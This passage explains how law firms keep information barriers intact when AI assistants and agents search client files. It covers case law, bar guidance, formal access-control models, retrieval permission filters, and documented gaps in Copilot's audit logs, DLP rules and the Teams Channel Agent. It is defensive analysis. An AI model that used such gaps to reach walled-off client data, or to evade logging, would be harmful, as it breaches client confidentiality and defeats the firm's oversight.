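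An English court applying *Bolkiah* to an AI assistant would probably ask whether the separation existed before the conflict did. A firm that removes Beta's folder from the assistant's search only when a conflict appears has built an ad hoc barrier, much as KPMG did. Pereyra proposes that firms confine every agent to a single client matter from the start, using the walls already recorded in their conflicts software. That would be closer to Lord Millett's established structure, but it would also prevent searches across old matters, which are the reason many firms buy an assistant. KPMG could delete the Lucy files, but deletion would not be enough for a firm that had already trained a model on similar files.

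### What the bar associations have said about AI

ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) warns that self-learning AI tools, which learn from what users type into them, might reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm whom a screen bars from seeing it. Such a tool might also give the information to lawyers who use it for another client without realising where it came from. The opinion concludes that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool, and that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

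That consent requirement may not cover many of the systems that firms now use. A firm can buy an assistant whose provider promises not to train on the firm's data, and a RAG assistant can show an Alpha lawyer the price memo without having been trained on it. But the harm the committee describes can arise equally from retrieval and saved notes, and Rule 1.6 applies to them in any case.

California has gone further than most states. The State Bar of California advises lawyers in its practical guidance to limit what AI agents can reach, monitor them, and reassess them as the software changes. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would amend the comment on Rule 5.1 to say that managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to establish internal policies on AI. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the change cannot take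 effect unless the state's Supreme Court adopts it.

*The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls*, by Intapp, which sells software for managing such walls, calls the Rule 5.1 comment "recently amended" in one place and proposed in another. It also says the amendment requires firms to give agents access controls for each matter. The State Bar's summary of the amendment mentions policies and procedures but no such controls. Controls for each matter may well be a good idea, and the practical guidance does call for access controls, but a firm should not cite the comment as requiring them.

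California has also passed SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), it bars lawyers from entering confidential or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system. Read literally, that might rule out a firm's own document assistant. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests only that lawyers may be unable to use some public consumer tools.

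Other states have concentrated on agents:

- **Florida.** A proposed opinion warns that an agent with broad access, asked only to manage a lawyer's calendar, could end up reviewing emails and transcribing meetings. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that an ethics committee would vote the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.
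- **New York.** The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, contain separate guidelines on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and agentic systems.
- **Oregon.** An opinion from February 2026 gives a qualified yes to agents that deal with prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

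An AI agent that conducts client intake interviews may learn a prospective client's secrets before anyone has checked for a conflict. If the firm already represents the other side, the screen is late from the first conversation unless the agent's notes are closed to everyone else until the check is complete.

### Is it a breach if only the agent reads the file?

Suppose someone has saved Beta's memo in the wrong folder, and an agent working for the Alpha team opens it during a search. If the associate cancels the task before seeing any result, has the screen failed?

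Pereyra takes the strict view that it has. He also says that if an agent remembers a fact from one matter and later works for the other side, the new work is "unambiguously" contaminated under current ethics rules. He cites no decision for this, and a strict rule would help his company sell its software.

The strict view has some support in the rules. Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access as well as disclosure, and opening Beta's memo while working for Alpha looks a lot like unauthorised access by the agent. The view also fits Lord Hope's reasoning, because a firm that waits for proof that a person learned something may never get it.

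But software routinely reads confidential files. Backup programs copy them, virus scanners inspect them, and the search index behind a RAG assistant can contain every passage in the store. If reading by a machine were enough for a breach, almost every firm with a search engine would already have breached its own screens. Pereyra could reply that the agent, unlike an indexing program, is working for Alpha. That distinction seems right, but it makes a breach depend on what the reading could be used for.

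Imputation and screening are also rules about people. They exist because lawyers remember what they learn and may share it, and in this example no lawyer has learned anything. KPMG could not make 168 people forget the prince's finances, but a firm may be able to delete an agent's session and any notes it saved, then restart the task without the memo. If the firm can prove that it did this before the agent produced anything for Alpha, it has a remedy that is unavailable when a person has read the memo.

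The argument that nobody saw anything is much weaker if the associate lets the task finish. The agent may recommend an opening bid without mentioning Beta, and the associate may never learn that it opened the memo. Neither the associate nor the firm can easily tell whether the memo affected the bid, and since the firm has to satisfy the court, that doubt counts against it.

California's proposed comment on Rule 1.6 offers a middle position. It would define "reveal" to include exposing confidential information to an AI tool where the exposure creates a "substantial risk" of use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. Lawyers would have to consider whether the tool keeps the data or trains on it, how secure it is, and whether unauthorised people could access the information. Under that test, the cancelled task might not count as revealing if the agent kept no notes, but the same retrieval might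 count if the agent had persistent memory. This test is more workable than Pereyra's, but a firm can still design its systems to meet his stricter standard, because it is far easier to prove that an agent never opened a file than that it opened the file and didn't use it.

### What the logs would have to record

Pereyra wants firms to log every retrieval, every context and every agent session, in enough detail to prove afterwards that no agent reached restricted material. Neither *LaSalle* nor *Bolkiah* sets a standard for such logs. But the questions in those cases, about when the screen began and whether information could have got through it, suggest what a useful log would contain:

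- **The matter and the person.** If the log shows only that "the assistant" opened a file, nobody can tell whether it was working for Alpha or Beta.
- **The wall in force at that moment.** Walls change as lawyers join and clients leave, so a list of today's restrictions does not prove what an agent could reach in March.
- **Everything that entered the context.** This includes passages that the answer did not cite, stray copies of restricted documents, and notes from earlier sessions.
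- **Refusals.** Intapp points out that an AI tool may respect a wall silently, leaving no record that it blocked anything. A log of refusals is some evidence that the wall was switched on.
- **What came out.** The firm needs to know which notes the agent saved, and where its drafts and messages went.

Intapp describes a gap between the end of a conflict check and the point when every system has applied the resulting wall. A gap of thirty seconds is usually harmless when people do the work, but an agent could open a matter and copy documents into it before the wall was complete. Intapp gives no figures for how often this happens. If the log recorded accurate times, a firm could at least find out whether an agent had acted during the gap.

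A log can prove that an agent did not open Beta's memo only if the log would have recorded the agent opening it. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected record in the audit log. This could happen by accident. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, chose not to notify customers. A firm that relied on those logs to certify a screen could have unknowingly signed a false statement.

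The firm can reduce this danger by testing the log as well as the wall. Intapp suggests giving a test agent a matter it should not be able to reach, then checking both what the agent finds and what the system records. The firm could also plant a harmless document the agent is allowed to open and confirm that an entry appears in the log. A successful test would not prove that the log had recorded everything since the test, but it would give a court more evidence than the firm's word alone.

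Even a complete log may be hard to use as evidence because it is full of confidential material. To show Beta that its memo never reached the Alpha team, the firm might have to reveal what that team searched for, and Alpha could refuse to allow it. KPMG had a similar problem, because unauthorised disclosure of the investment agency's affairs was a crime in Brunei. The agency did not let KPMG reveal the details of their relationship until after the first hearing, so KPMG had trouble presenting its case and was criticised for an apparent lack of candour. A firm could plan for this by getting both clients to agree, when they consent to the screen, that an independent reviewer may inspect the logs and report only whether any information crossed the screen.

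## How does computer security define a wall between conflicting clients?

Anyone who reviews a firm's logs or writes software to enforce a screen has to know what counts as information crossing it. Computer scientists have worked on such definitions since the late 1960s, first for the military and later for banks. According to Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, designers have to convince other people that a system is secure, so they state the policy as a formal mathematical model and then show that the system obeys it. Such a proof covers only what is in the model, and some of what the model leaves out matters a lot for AI assistants.

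### The military starting point

The US military grades documents as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. It also puts some of them in compartments by subject, such as nuclear weapons, which are a formal version of need to know. A label therefore has two parts, a level and a set of compartments. One label (a, C) "dominates" another (b, D) if its level is at least as high (a ≥ b) and its compartments include all of the other's (C ⊇ D). An officer with a top-secret clearance but no compartments can't read a document with the label (secret, {nuclear}).

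In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, turned this scheme into rules for computers. Two of them matter here:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a document only if the program's label dominates the document's.
- **No writing down.** A program may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the program's.

The need for the second rule is less obvious. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains it with three users. Tom has a private file that Dick may read and Harry may not. Harry gives Dick a text editor with a hidden function that copies the file and lets Harry read the copy. Dick has done nothing wrong, and the ACL on Tom's file still works, but it doesn't cover copies. If Tom and Dick have secret clearances and Harry has none, the second rule stops the leak, because an editor that can read secret files can't write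 to anything below secret. If Harry also has a secret clearance, security levels don't stop the leak. They wouldn't separate the Alpha and Beta teams either, because neither team outranks the other, so a firm would have to use compartments.

The rule against writing down applies to programs, not people. An officer with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter, because the military trusts officers to leave the secrets out. Sandhu doesn't extend that trust to programs, and assumes that anything a program has read may end up in anything it writes. This assumption fits language models, since anything in a model's context can affect its answer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, similarly treats the assistant as untrusted and lets it reach documents only through a gate that applies the organisation's policy.

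### Brewer and Nash's wall

A bank's barrier has a feature that military secrecy lacks. A new analyst may be free to work for either Alpha or Beta, but working for one rules out the other. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, built a model around this, with three layers:

- An object is a file with information about one company.
- A company dataset contains all the objects about the same company.
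- A conflict class contains the datasets of companies that compete with each other.

In the running example, Alpha's and Beta's datasets form one conflict class, and Gamma's dataset is alone in another. The system keeps a table, N, with a row for each person and a column for each object. Each cell starts as false and becomes true when the person in that row opens the object in that column.

Under the read rule, a person may open a new object only if every object they have already opened is either in the same dataset as the new one or in a different conflict class. If x(o) is the conflict class of object o and y(o) is its dataset, person u may open object r when every object c that u has already opened (N(u, c) is true) satisfies x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

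Suppose a new associate, Ines, has opened nothing, so she may start anywhere. She opens Alpha's valuation and then one of Gamma's contracts, which the system allows because Gamma is in a different conflict class. When she tries to open Beta's memo, the system blocks her because the memo is in the same class as Alpha's valuation but in a different dataset. If she had opened Beta's memo first, the system would have blocked Alpha's valuation instead.

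The read rule alone does not stop information from crossing the wall. A second associate, Omar, works for Beta and Gamma, which the rule permits. Ines copies Alpha's valuation into a Gamma file, perhaps by accident. When Omar opens that file, he has both bidders' figures, although neither associate has opened anything the read rule forbids.

Brewer and Nash close this route with a write rule. A person may write to an object only if the read rule lets them open it and they can't read any unsanitised object in another company's dataset. Sanitised information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Ines has opened Alpha's valuation, so she can't write to Gamma's file.

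From these rules Brewer and Nash derive four theorems:

- **T1.** Once a person has opened an object, the only others they can open are in the same company dataset or in a different conflict class.
- **T2.** A person can have access to at most one company dataset in each conflict class.
- **T3.** If a conflict class contains n company datasets, the firm needs at least n people for every object to be open to somebody.
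- **T4.** Unsanitised information stays within its own company dataset, while sanitised information can flow anywhere.

T3 follows from T2. Each person can cover only one dataset in a class, so two rival bidders need at least two people and five car makers need at least five. More people may be needed, because they choose freely which datasets to open. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car maker but have all opened files from the same oil company, which leaves nobody to cover its competitor.

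T3 also covers only read access. Once Ines has opened both Alpha's and Gamma's files, she can write to neither. Two people are enough to read everything, but a firm needs three if it wants each of the three clients to have someone who can write for it at any one time.

T2 does not allow for the senior partner who oversees both bids, or for the risk managers in the German banks. A firm that employs such people has to exempt them from the rules, and T4 then guarantees nothing about what they write.

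### Could the military model do the same job?

Brewer and Nash argue that fixed compartments can't define a wall between conflicting clients. They tried giving each client a compartment and each person a fixed set of them, with at most one from any conflict class. Three classes of three companies give 27 possible sets. The three clients here give two, {Alpha, Gamma} and {Beta, Gamma}.

This mostly works, but Brewer and Nash found two faults. Suppose Omar falls ill and a manager wants Ines to take over Beta's file. The manager needs to know whether she has already opened anything of Alpha's, but her clearance shows only what she is allowed to open. The fixed sets also take away her free choice at the start. Giving everyone every compartment would restore that choice but remove the wall.

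Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disputed the conclusion and argued that Brewer and Nash's own model was too restrictive to use, because a consultant with two clients could not write anything into the system. Sandhu traced the problem to the model's failure to distinguish a person from the programs acting for that person.

Sandhu's alternative gives every label one slot for each conflict class. Ines starts with (–, –). Opening Alpha's valuation raises her label to (Alpha, –), and opening Gamma's contract raises it to (Alpha, Gamma). Her label can rise but never fall, and the system refuses any request that would put two names in one slot. When she logs in, she chooses a label for the session that is no higher than her own, and it stays fixed until she logs out:

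- In an (Alpha, –) session, her programs can read and write Alpha's files but can't write to Gamma's.
- In a (–, Gamma) session, they can read and write Gamma's files but can't read Alpha's.
- In an (Alpha, Gamma) session, they can read both clients' files but can write only to files that carry both names.

Ines can therefore work for both clients, but no program she runs can copy Alpha's valuation into Gamma's file. She could still remember the figure and type it in. Sandhu thinks computer security can't prevent that, since she could just as easily tell Omar over the phone.

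The practical criticism is hard to answer. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether Bell and LaPadula's model can express the wall. Sandhu's rising label supplies the history that Brewer and Nash said was missing, but labels don't normally change in the standard model. Sandhu also needs an artificial top label, never assigned to anyone, for any mixture of Alpha's and Beta's information. The 1993 article concedes that one could instead say the policy "does not quite fit within a lattice". A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a combined label.

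### Whose history counts when an agent does the reading?

Brewer and Nash warn against treating each pairing of a user and a process as a separate subject with its own access record, because a person could then open two competitors' datasets by using a different process for each.

The record of what has been opened has to follow the person who set the task, across every session. If each agent session started with an empty access record, Ines could ask one session to summarise Alpha's valuation and a second to summarise Beta's memo. She would then know what was in both files, even though neither session had read both. Resetting the record can seem reasonable with AI agents because a new session usually starts with an empty context.

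A single account for the whole firm causes the opposite problem. After it opened its first Alpha file, the read rule would stop it from opening Beta's files for anyone, including Beta's own lawyers. The firm would have to exempt the account, and the rule would then not restrict anyone using it. Sandhu says each person must have exactly one identity in the system, because someone with two could use one for each competitor.

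A firm that uses agents therefore needs a record for each person, which limits what any of that person's agents may open, and a record for each session, which limits where that session's agent may write. Sandhu's scheme has both, although any notes an agent saved for later would need the label of the session in which it wrote them.

Brewer and Nash's table would also record Ines as having opened any file her agent opened, even if she never saw it. This is close to Pereyra's strict view of a breach. Suppose a new associate asks an agent a general question about the target before joining either team. The agent opens whichever bidder's file ranks first in the search, and from then on the associate can work only for that bidder. Search ranking would then determine what Brewer and Nash treat as a free choice. To avoid that, a firm would have to assign the associate to a client before switching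 the agent on.

### Revisions and a machine check

Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxed the write rule and let the conflicts change as information moved. In the example, roughly, Ines could copy Alpha's valuation into Gamma's file, but the file would then conflict with Beta's dataset, so nobody who has read Beta's papers could open it. Kessler proved that under the revised rules nobody can get sensitive information from two objects that conflict with each other. However, the revised rules create more walls, and Omar might lose access to a Gamma file he needs because of what Ines copied into it.

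Another objection, which the computer scientist T. Y. Lin raised in 1989, is that conflicts are not transitive. Suppose Beta is also suing a supplier, Delta. Beta conflicts with both Alpha and Delta, but Alpha and Delta don't conflict with each other. Brewer and Nash put each dataset in exactly one conflict class. If the firm puts all three companies in the same class, it keeps Alpha's lawyers out of Delta's files for no reason, and if it separates them, it misses a real conflict. A list of conflicting pairs would suit a law firm better. *The Limes Security Model for Information Flow Control* goes further by not assuming that conflict always runs both ways.

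Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, rechecked the original model with two pieces of software, an automated solver called {log} and a proof assistant called Coq. They proved all four theorems, but first they had to tighten the definitions:

- Brewer and Nash never defined "flow", which T4 depends on. The researchers adapted Kessler's definition, in which information flows along a chain of people who each read one file and then write to the next.
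- The original paper doesn't make clear whether permission to write includes permission to read. The researchers disagreed among themselves about what Brewer and Nash had meant, so they modelled both readings.
- The write rule can take away a permission that someone already has, and the original paper leaves this implicit. Ines can edit Alpha's files until she opens one of Gamma's, and after that she can edit neither.

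Capozucca and colleagues suggest warning users before they open a file that would make them lose write access. An agent would need a similar warning, because a single stray Gamma document in its search results could leave it unable to save its work halfway through a long task for Alpha.

A later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, states that the original proof has "a major flaw", citing Lin. The 2024 check suggests that the theorems hold under the tighter definitions, at least where conflicts fall into separate classes. Capozucca and colleagues did not check whether a person could get information indirectly from two conflicting clients. T2 and T4 seem to imply that this can't happen, but the researchers leave the proof for future work.

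### The high-water mark

Sandhu's rising label is a version of an older idea, the high-water mark. The System Development Corporation used it in the late 1960s in ADEPT-50, a shared computer system installed at several sites in the Pentagon. When a user created a file, the system gave it the highest security level among the files the user had opened since logging in, along with all of those files' compartments. Under this rule, a law firm associate who opened Beta's memo and then wrote a lunch rota in the same session would produce a rota with Beta's label.

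The mark can't fall during a session, so labels tend to become stricter than the contents require. In AI agents, this tendency is called label creep. Landwehr points out that staff then have to downgrade files routinely, which makes a careless or dishonest downgrade harder to notice. In ADEPT-50, the mark controlled only the labels of new files, so a program with a hidden function could still copy secrets into an existing unclassified file.

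### Noninterference

All these rules control which files people and programs may open and change. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) focuses instead on what users see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Formally, let w be a sequence of commands from the system's users, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible w, each user in H sees the same output after w as after p(w).

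Suppose the Beta team saves its price memo, and Ines, Alpha's lawyer, then asks an assistant for a sensible opening bid. The assistant recommends $42.10. If it would have recommended $39 had the Beta team done nothing that day and everything else stayed the same, then Beta's work has affected what Ines sees, even if no Beta text ever reached her.

The definition also covers subtler leaks, such as revealing that a file exists. If an assistant tells Ines that it has hidden three results because of a wall, she learns that three files exist. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, other people's commands on a file must not affect what a particular user sees. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always tell that user it doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it.

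Noninterference is much easier to define than to establish for an AI assistant. It has to hold for every possible sequence of commands, so a test can reveal interference but can't rule it out. Language models also often give different answers to the same question, so a single difference could be chance. A tester would have to run each history many times and compare the range of answers. The definition also covers only users' commands. If Beta's memo was already in the system at the start, deleting the Beta team's commands would not remove it, and a leak could go undetected.

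A firm doesn't want complete noninterference. If Beta announces its bid publicly, Alpha's assistant should be able to use the announcement. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this with policies that let two groups communicate only through a named channel. They prefer this to the common practice of exempting "trusted" programs from the policy. Similarly, the firm could specify the few actions, such as an approved release, through which the senior partner's assistant may carry information across the wall, rather than exempt the assistant from it.

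### Sanitisation and machine-written summaries

T4 makes a large exception for sanitised information. Analysts need to compare competitors, so Brewer and Nash put sanitised information in a dataset that everyone may read. They note that disguising the source works only if there is enough data to stop people from working out what it is. They assume that sanitisation is possible because their paper is not about inference. As evidence that this works in practice, they cite another paper by Brewer.

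Later work has mostly kept this assumption or set it aside. Sandhu's 1993 article treats a sanitising program as an exception to the normal ordering of labels, and Capozucca and colleagues leave the method of sanitising outside their model. Goguen and Meseguer had already excluded inference from theirs. Landwehr's survey distinguishes three problems here:

- **Sanitisation.** Someone has to decide when a document has lost enough sensitive content to deserve a lower label.
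- **Aggregation.** Harmless pieces can be secret in combination. Landwehr's example is a picture of the Statue of Liberty and a caption giving the location of a secret weapon.
- **Inference.** People can combine answers they are allowed to have with a little outside knowledge, and work out something they are not allowed to know.

In 1981 Landwehr doubted that anyone could build a completely general sanitising program, though he expected automated help with highly formatted documents. A language model can look like that general program because it will write a fluent, anonymous summary of almost anything, but the summary can still reveal whom it describes. Suppose the firm's assistant turns Beta's memo into a market note, reporting that an unnamed bidder for a listed company has board approval to pay up to $42 a share. Alpha would know that the bidder is Beta, because they are the only two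 bidders, and better wording wouldn't prevent this. A note that gave average premiums across fifty past deals might be safe.

If the firm files that note as sanitised, Beta's price can reach anyone without violating T4. Any person or software that applies the "sanitised" label therefore has to be trustworthy. *Privacy Conductor* treats a language model as untrusted when it answers questions but as trusted when it labels documents, because wrong labels make the gate enforce the wrong policy.

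*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a design for AI agents, uses a second call to a language model to check each proposed output against the protected records. The checker approves an output only if its meaning is unrelated to all of them. It would probably block the market note, but also useful summaries of the memo, since any faithful summary is related to the memo. It gives the firm no guidance on how to write a safe summary. The check uses only the protected records and the proposed output, not what the reader already knows, so it could miss a case like Landwehr's, in which someone already has the picture and the output supplies the caption.

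A cautious firm would give a machine-written summary the labels of every client whose files went into it, and have an authorised person decide whether to release it more widely. That person could also misjudge what readers will infer from it, but a lawyer on the deal at least knows how many bidders there are.

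## Do permission checks at retrieval keep documents on the right side?

The surest way to keep Beta's price out of a summary is to keep the memo out of the model's context. Most document assistants try to do this with a permission check on every search. The software checks the user against the ACL of each document it finds and passes on only those the user may open. This resembles Brewer and Nash's read rule, except that the result depends only on what Ines may open today, not on what she has opened before.

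### How the filter works

An assistant usually doesn't search the original files. It searches an index, which is a separate copy of their text, and copying the text does not copy the permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how a team of engineers dealt with this for a customer that wanted briefings written from sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system:

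1. A program reads each file along with the people and groups who may open it. Many files inherit their permissions from a folder or site, so the program works out the full list for each one.
2. The program replaces names and email addresses with permanent ID numbers, because names and addresses change.
3. It stores the list in the index, next to the file's text.
4. When Ines asks a question, the software looks up her ID and her groups. It then adds a condition to the search, so that the search returns only passages whose lists include her or one of her groups.
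5. The model receives those passages and nothing else from the index.

Some systems search first and filter afterwards, which works less well. Suppose the ten passages closest to Ines's question about an opening bid include eight from Beta's files. The software drops those eight and the model answers from the other two, although useful Alpha passages may have ranked eleventh and twelfth. Ines might also infer from a thin answer that something is missing. The engineers list filtering after retrieval among the mistakes to avoid, because by then the restricted text has reached the application.

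A permission filter at retrieval is the strongest simple control available. A model can't quote, paraphrase or hint at a passage it never received, however the user words the question. The check is ordinary software that gives the same result every time, so a firm can test it with a planted document. It can't remove anything the model learned in training or stop the model from working out a good bid from public accounts, but neither involves a document crossing the barrier at retrieval.

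The main weakness of copied permissions is that they go out of date. Suppose Gamma decides to bid for the target too, and at noon the firm removes Ines from Gamma's files. SharePoint blocks her immediately. But if the indexing program doesn't run again until midnight, the index still lists her, and for twelve hours the assistant can quote to her from contracts she is no longer allowed to open. The firm in *LaSalle* lost because of a much longer gap, even though no one proved a leak. The engineers suggest running the program more often or whenever permissions change, though their own customer accepted a limited delay.

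Amazon's cloud business, AWS, closes most of this gap with a second check. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains how its assistant, Amazon Quick, can search SharePoint. The software first filters files by the permissions it copied at the last update, then uses Ines's own sign-in to check with SharePoint whether she can still open each remaining file. A lawyer who has just joined a matter may have to wait for the next update, since the first filter could still drop the files, but wrongly withholding a file is safer than wrongly showing one. The protection is optional, and an administrator can switch it on only when creating the collection of documents.

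The live check also depends on where the files are stored. For documents in Amazon's S3 storage service, AWS says that permission changes take effect at the next update. It also warns customers to remove an old identity from access control lists before reassigning it, because a new employee given a former employee's email address could otherwise get that person's access.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the barriers it inherits

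Microsoft publishes unusually detailed documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. Microsoft keeps one index of SharePoint files for the whole organisation and another for each user that covers their mailbox. Copilot shows users only results they already have access to. If the permissions on Beta's memo are right, an Alpha associate who asks Copilot about the bid should get nothing from the memo.

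An organisation can use Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, to add a barrier on top of the permissions. An administrator sorts staff into groups called segments, such as the Alpha team and the Beta team, and writes a policy that separates two segments. Microsoft says the policy stops people in one segment from chatting with, calling or sharing files with people in the other in Teams, its messaging product, and controls access to SharePoint sites.

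To open a SharePoint site with segments, a person needs both permission and a matching segment. According to Microsoft's *Associate information segments with SharePoint sites*, anyone outside the segments gets an error when opening the site and can't find it in search. If somebody mistakenly shares Beta's site with the whole firm, the barrier still keeps the Alpha team out. Because Copilot returns only what the user can open, it should respect the barrier too. *Control 1.22*, a third-party guide for financial firms last updated in April 2026, says that it does.

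But a firm can switch Purview barriers on and still leave a good deal uncovered:

- They don't restrict email. If someone once sent Beta's memo to Ines by mistake, it is still in her mailbox, and Copilot can find it months after she has forgotten about it.
- Every team in Teams has a SharePoint site for its files, and barriers don't cover that site by default, according to Microsoft. Teams that existed before the firm switched barriers on start in an "Open" mode, in which no barrier applies until an administrator changes it.
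- When a new policy removes someone from a group chat, that person can still read the old messages.
- People without a segment bypass the barriers altogether, *Control 1.22* warns. A new starter whose department is missing from the staff directory could be one of them.

Microsoft's older mode allows only one segment per person, so Ines couldn't belong to both an Alpha segment and a Gamma segment. The newer mode allows up to ten per person, according to *Control 1.22*, and up to 5,000 across the organisation. That is plenty for a bank that separates a few divisions, but a large law firm with a separate wall for each matter could run out, even though Microsoft gives lawyers for conflicting clients as an example use.

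### The agent that doesn't honour the barrier

*Control 1.22* names the Channel Agent in Teams, which answers questions from everyone in a shared channel, as the biggest remaining risk. Microsoft confirms in its compliance documentation that information barriers "aren't supported for Channel Agent", so the agent might return information that crosses them.

Most of the difficulty comes from shared channels, where the software checks the permissions of the person who asks the agent a question but not those of everybody else who will read the answer. Microsoft warns the person asking about this. Its setup guide says that if the agent can't confirm that everyone may open the files behind an answer, it asks that person whether to share the answer with the group. This leaves the decision to a busy employee who may not know where the barriers are.

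Information can also get out through meetings. According to Microsoft's setup guide, users can add the agent to a meeting, and it then summarizes the transcript. If nobody rejects the summary within 24 hours, the agent can use it to answer any member of the channel, including people who weren't at the meeting and can't open the transcript. If an Alpha partner told four colleagues the client's bidding limit in a meeting on Monday, the agent could be sharing it with forty people by Wednesday.

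The Channel Agent is still a preview feature. Microsoft by default adds one to each new channel that an eligible user creates, so administrators who don't want it need to block it. The two Microsoft pages also conflict on one safeguard. According to the compliance page, an organisation can't use data-loss-prevention rules to stop the agent from summarising labelled files, but according to the setup guide, the agent won't use files whose rules forbid AI use. Until Microsoft resolves this, a firm would be wise to assume that the rules won't stop the agent, or to test whether they do.

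Other agents have gaps too. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists labels and data-loss-prevention rules as fully covering Microsoft 365 Copilot's agents, but lists only data classification for Facilitator, an agent that takes meeting notes. Testing Copilot against a firm's barriers therefore doesn't test every agent its staff can reach from the same screen.

### Labels and data-loss-prevention rules

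Permission filters don't help with the senior partner who oversees both bids, because the partner is allowed to open everything. Sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention (DLP) rules can help because they let a firm block Copilot from using a file that a person is allowed to read.

A label can encrypt a file and give each reader particular rights, such as EXTRACT, the right to copy text. If the partner can view Beta's memo but lacks the EXTRACT right, Copilot won't summarise the memo, though it may offer a link to it. A DLP rule has the same effect for every file or email with a chosen label. If the firm put such a rule on a "Beta confidential" label, the $42 figure would stay out of the model's context when the partner asked for a note to the Alpha team.

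The rule would be inconvenient because it depends on the label, not on which client the user is working for. It would stop Copilot from summarising the memo even for a lawyer writing to Beta itself. Whoever encrypts a file also always keeps the EXTRACT right, so if the partner encrypted the memo, Copilot could still use it for the partner, the one reader the firm was worried about.

Labels can also follow information into new documents. When Copilot creates a document from labelled files, it generally copies the label across, and if it can't apply the label, it doesn't add the text. This is a practical version of the high-water mark, but a label on a whole SharePoint site or team doesn't pass to the files and messages inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. If people discuss the memo in a chat, Beta's price could lose the label it had in the memo.

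### How legal AI products inherit a wall

Law firms often keep the official record of a wall in conflicts software rather than in the document store. An AI product can apply the wall by relying on the document system's permissions, which the conflicts software has already updated, or by connecting directly to the record of walls, as Harvey began to do with Intapp Walls in July 2026.

The indirect way works only after the document system has applied the wall, and only for files in that system. The direct way could also cover files that lawyers have uploaded to the AI product, even if those files have no useful ACL. Neither way helps if someone has filed Beta's memo under Alpha.

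### When the permissions are wrong

A permission filter enforces the ACL as written, so it can't fix oversharing. Microsoft calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" for organisations introducing Copilot, and it sells tools to reduce it. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, blames configuration more than bad intent. For example, someone accepts a default that shares a file with everyone, or a folder's permissions no longer match those of its site.

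Microsoft advises starting small. Minasyan describes an optional pilot in which a few employees use Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. The organisation then cleans up permissions as it gives Copilot to more people, and keeps monitoring afterwards. By default, a weekly scan looks for sensitive files and overly broad links on the 100 most active sites. Starting with active sites is sensible, but a forgotten copy of Beta's memo is more likely to be on an unused one. A separate tool flags sites that are inactive or have no owner, so a firm that cares about barriers needs both this tool and the weekly scan.

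For a site that needs urgent attention, an administrator can hide it from Copilot and from organisation-wide search while somebody corrects the permissions. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* sets out several limits on this:

- The setting doesn't change the permissions, so anyone who could open a file before can still open it directly.
- People can still find files that they own or have recently used.
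- On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to reach Copilot.
- Hiding too many sites gives Copilot less to work from and makes its answers worse.

The last point gives firms an incentive not to hide sites. A firm buys an assistant because it searches widely, and each hidden site makes the purchase look less worthwhile.

The evidence on how many organisations review their permissions comes mainly from companies that sell related software. The low rate of reviews in Syskit's survey measures how well organisations prepare, not how often documents leak, and a vendor has a reason to publish an alarming number. The low rate is still believable, because reviewing years of old permissions is dull work and switching on an assistant is easy.

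For an information barrier, whether a particular document is exposed matters more than the average amount of oversharing. A firm that overshares ten thousand lunch menus but correctly restricts a price memo is better protected than one that overshares only the memo.

### When the software is wrong

In early 2026, Copilot Chat processed some emails labelled "Confidential" even though organisations had set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop it from doing so. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January. In a notice dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out by 10 February.

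In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the users had written the emails themselves and that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) suggests that Copilot could presumably also read the messages quoted in those threads, including ones the users had received. But the users had received those messages legitimately.

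So the fault didn't let an Alpha associate read a Beta lawyer's email, but it matters more for the senior partner. Suppose the partner had emailed the $42 figure to the Beta team under a "Confidential" label, and the firm relied on a DLP rule to keep such emails out of Copilot. While the fault lasted, the email could have entered the model's context when the partner asked Copilot to draft a note to the Alpha team. Microsoft's statement that its access controls "remained intact" would be true, but the firm would have lost the control that separated the two clients. Neither Microsoft nor the press reports describe a case like this.

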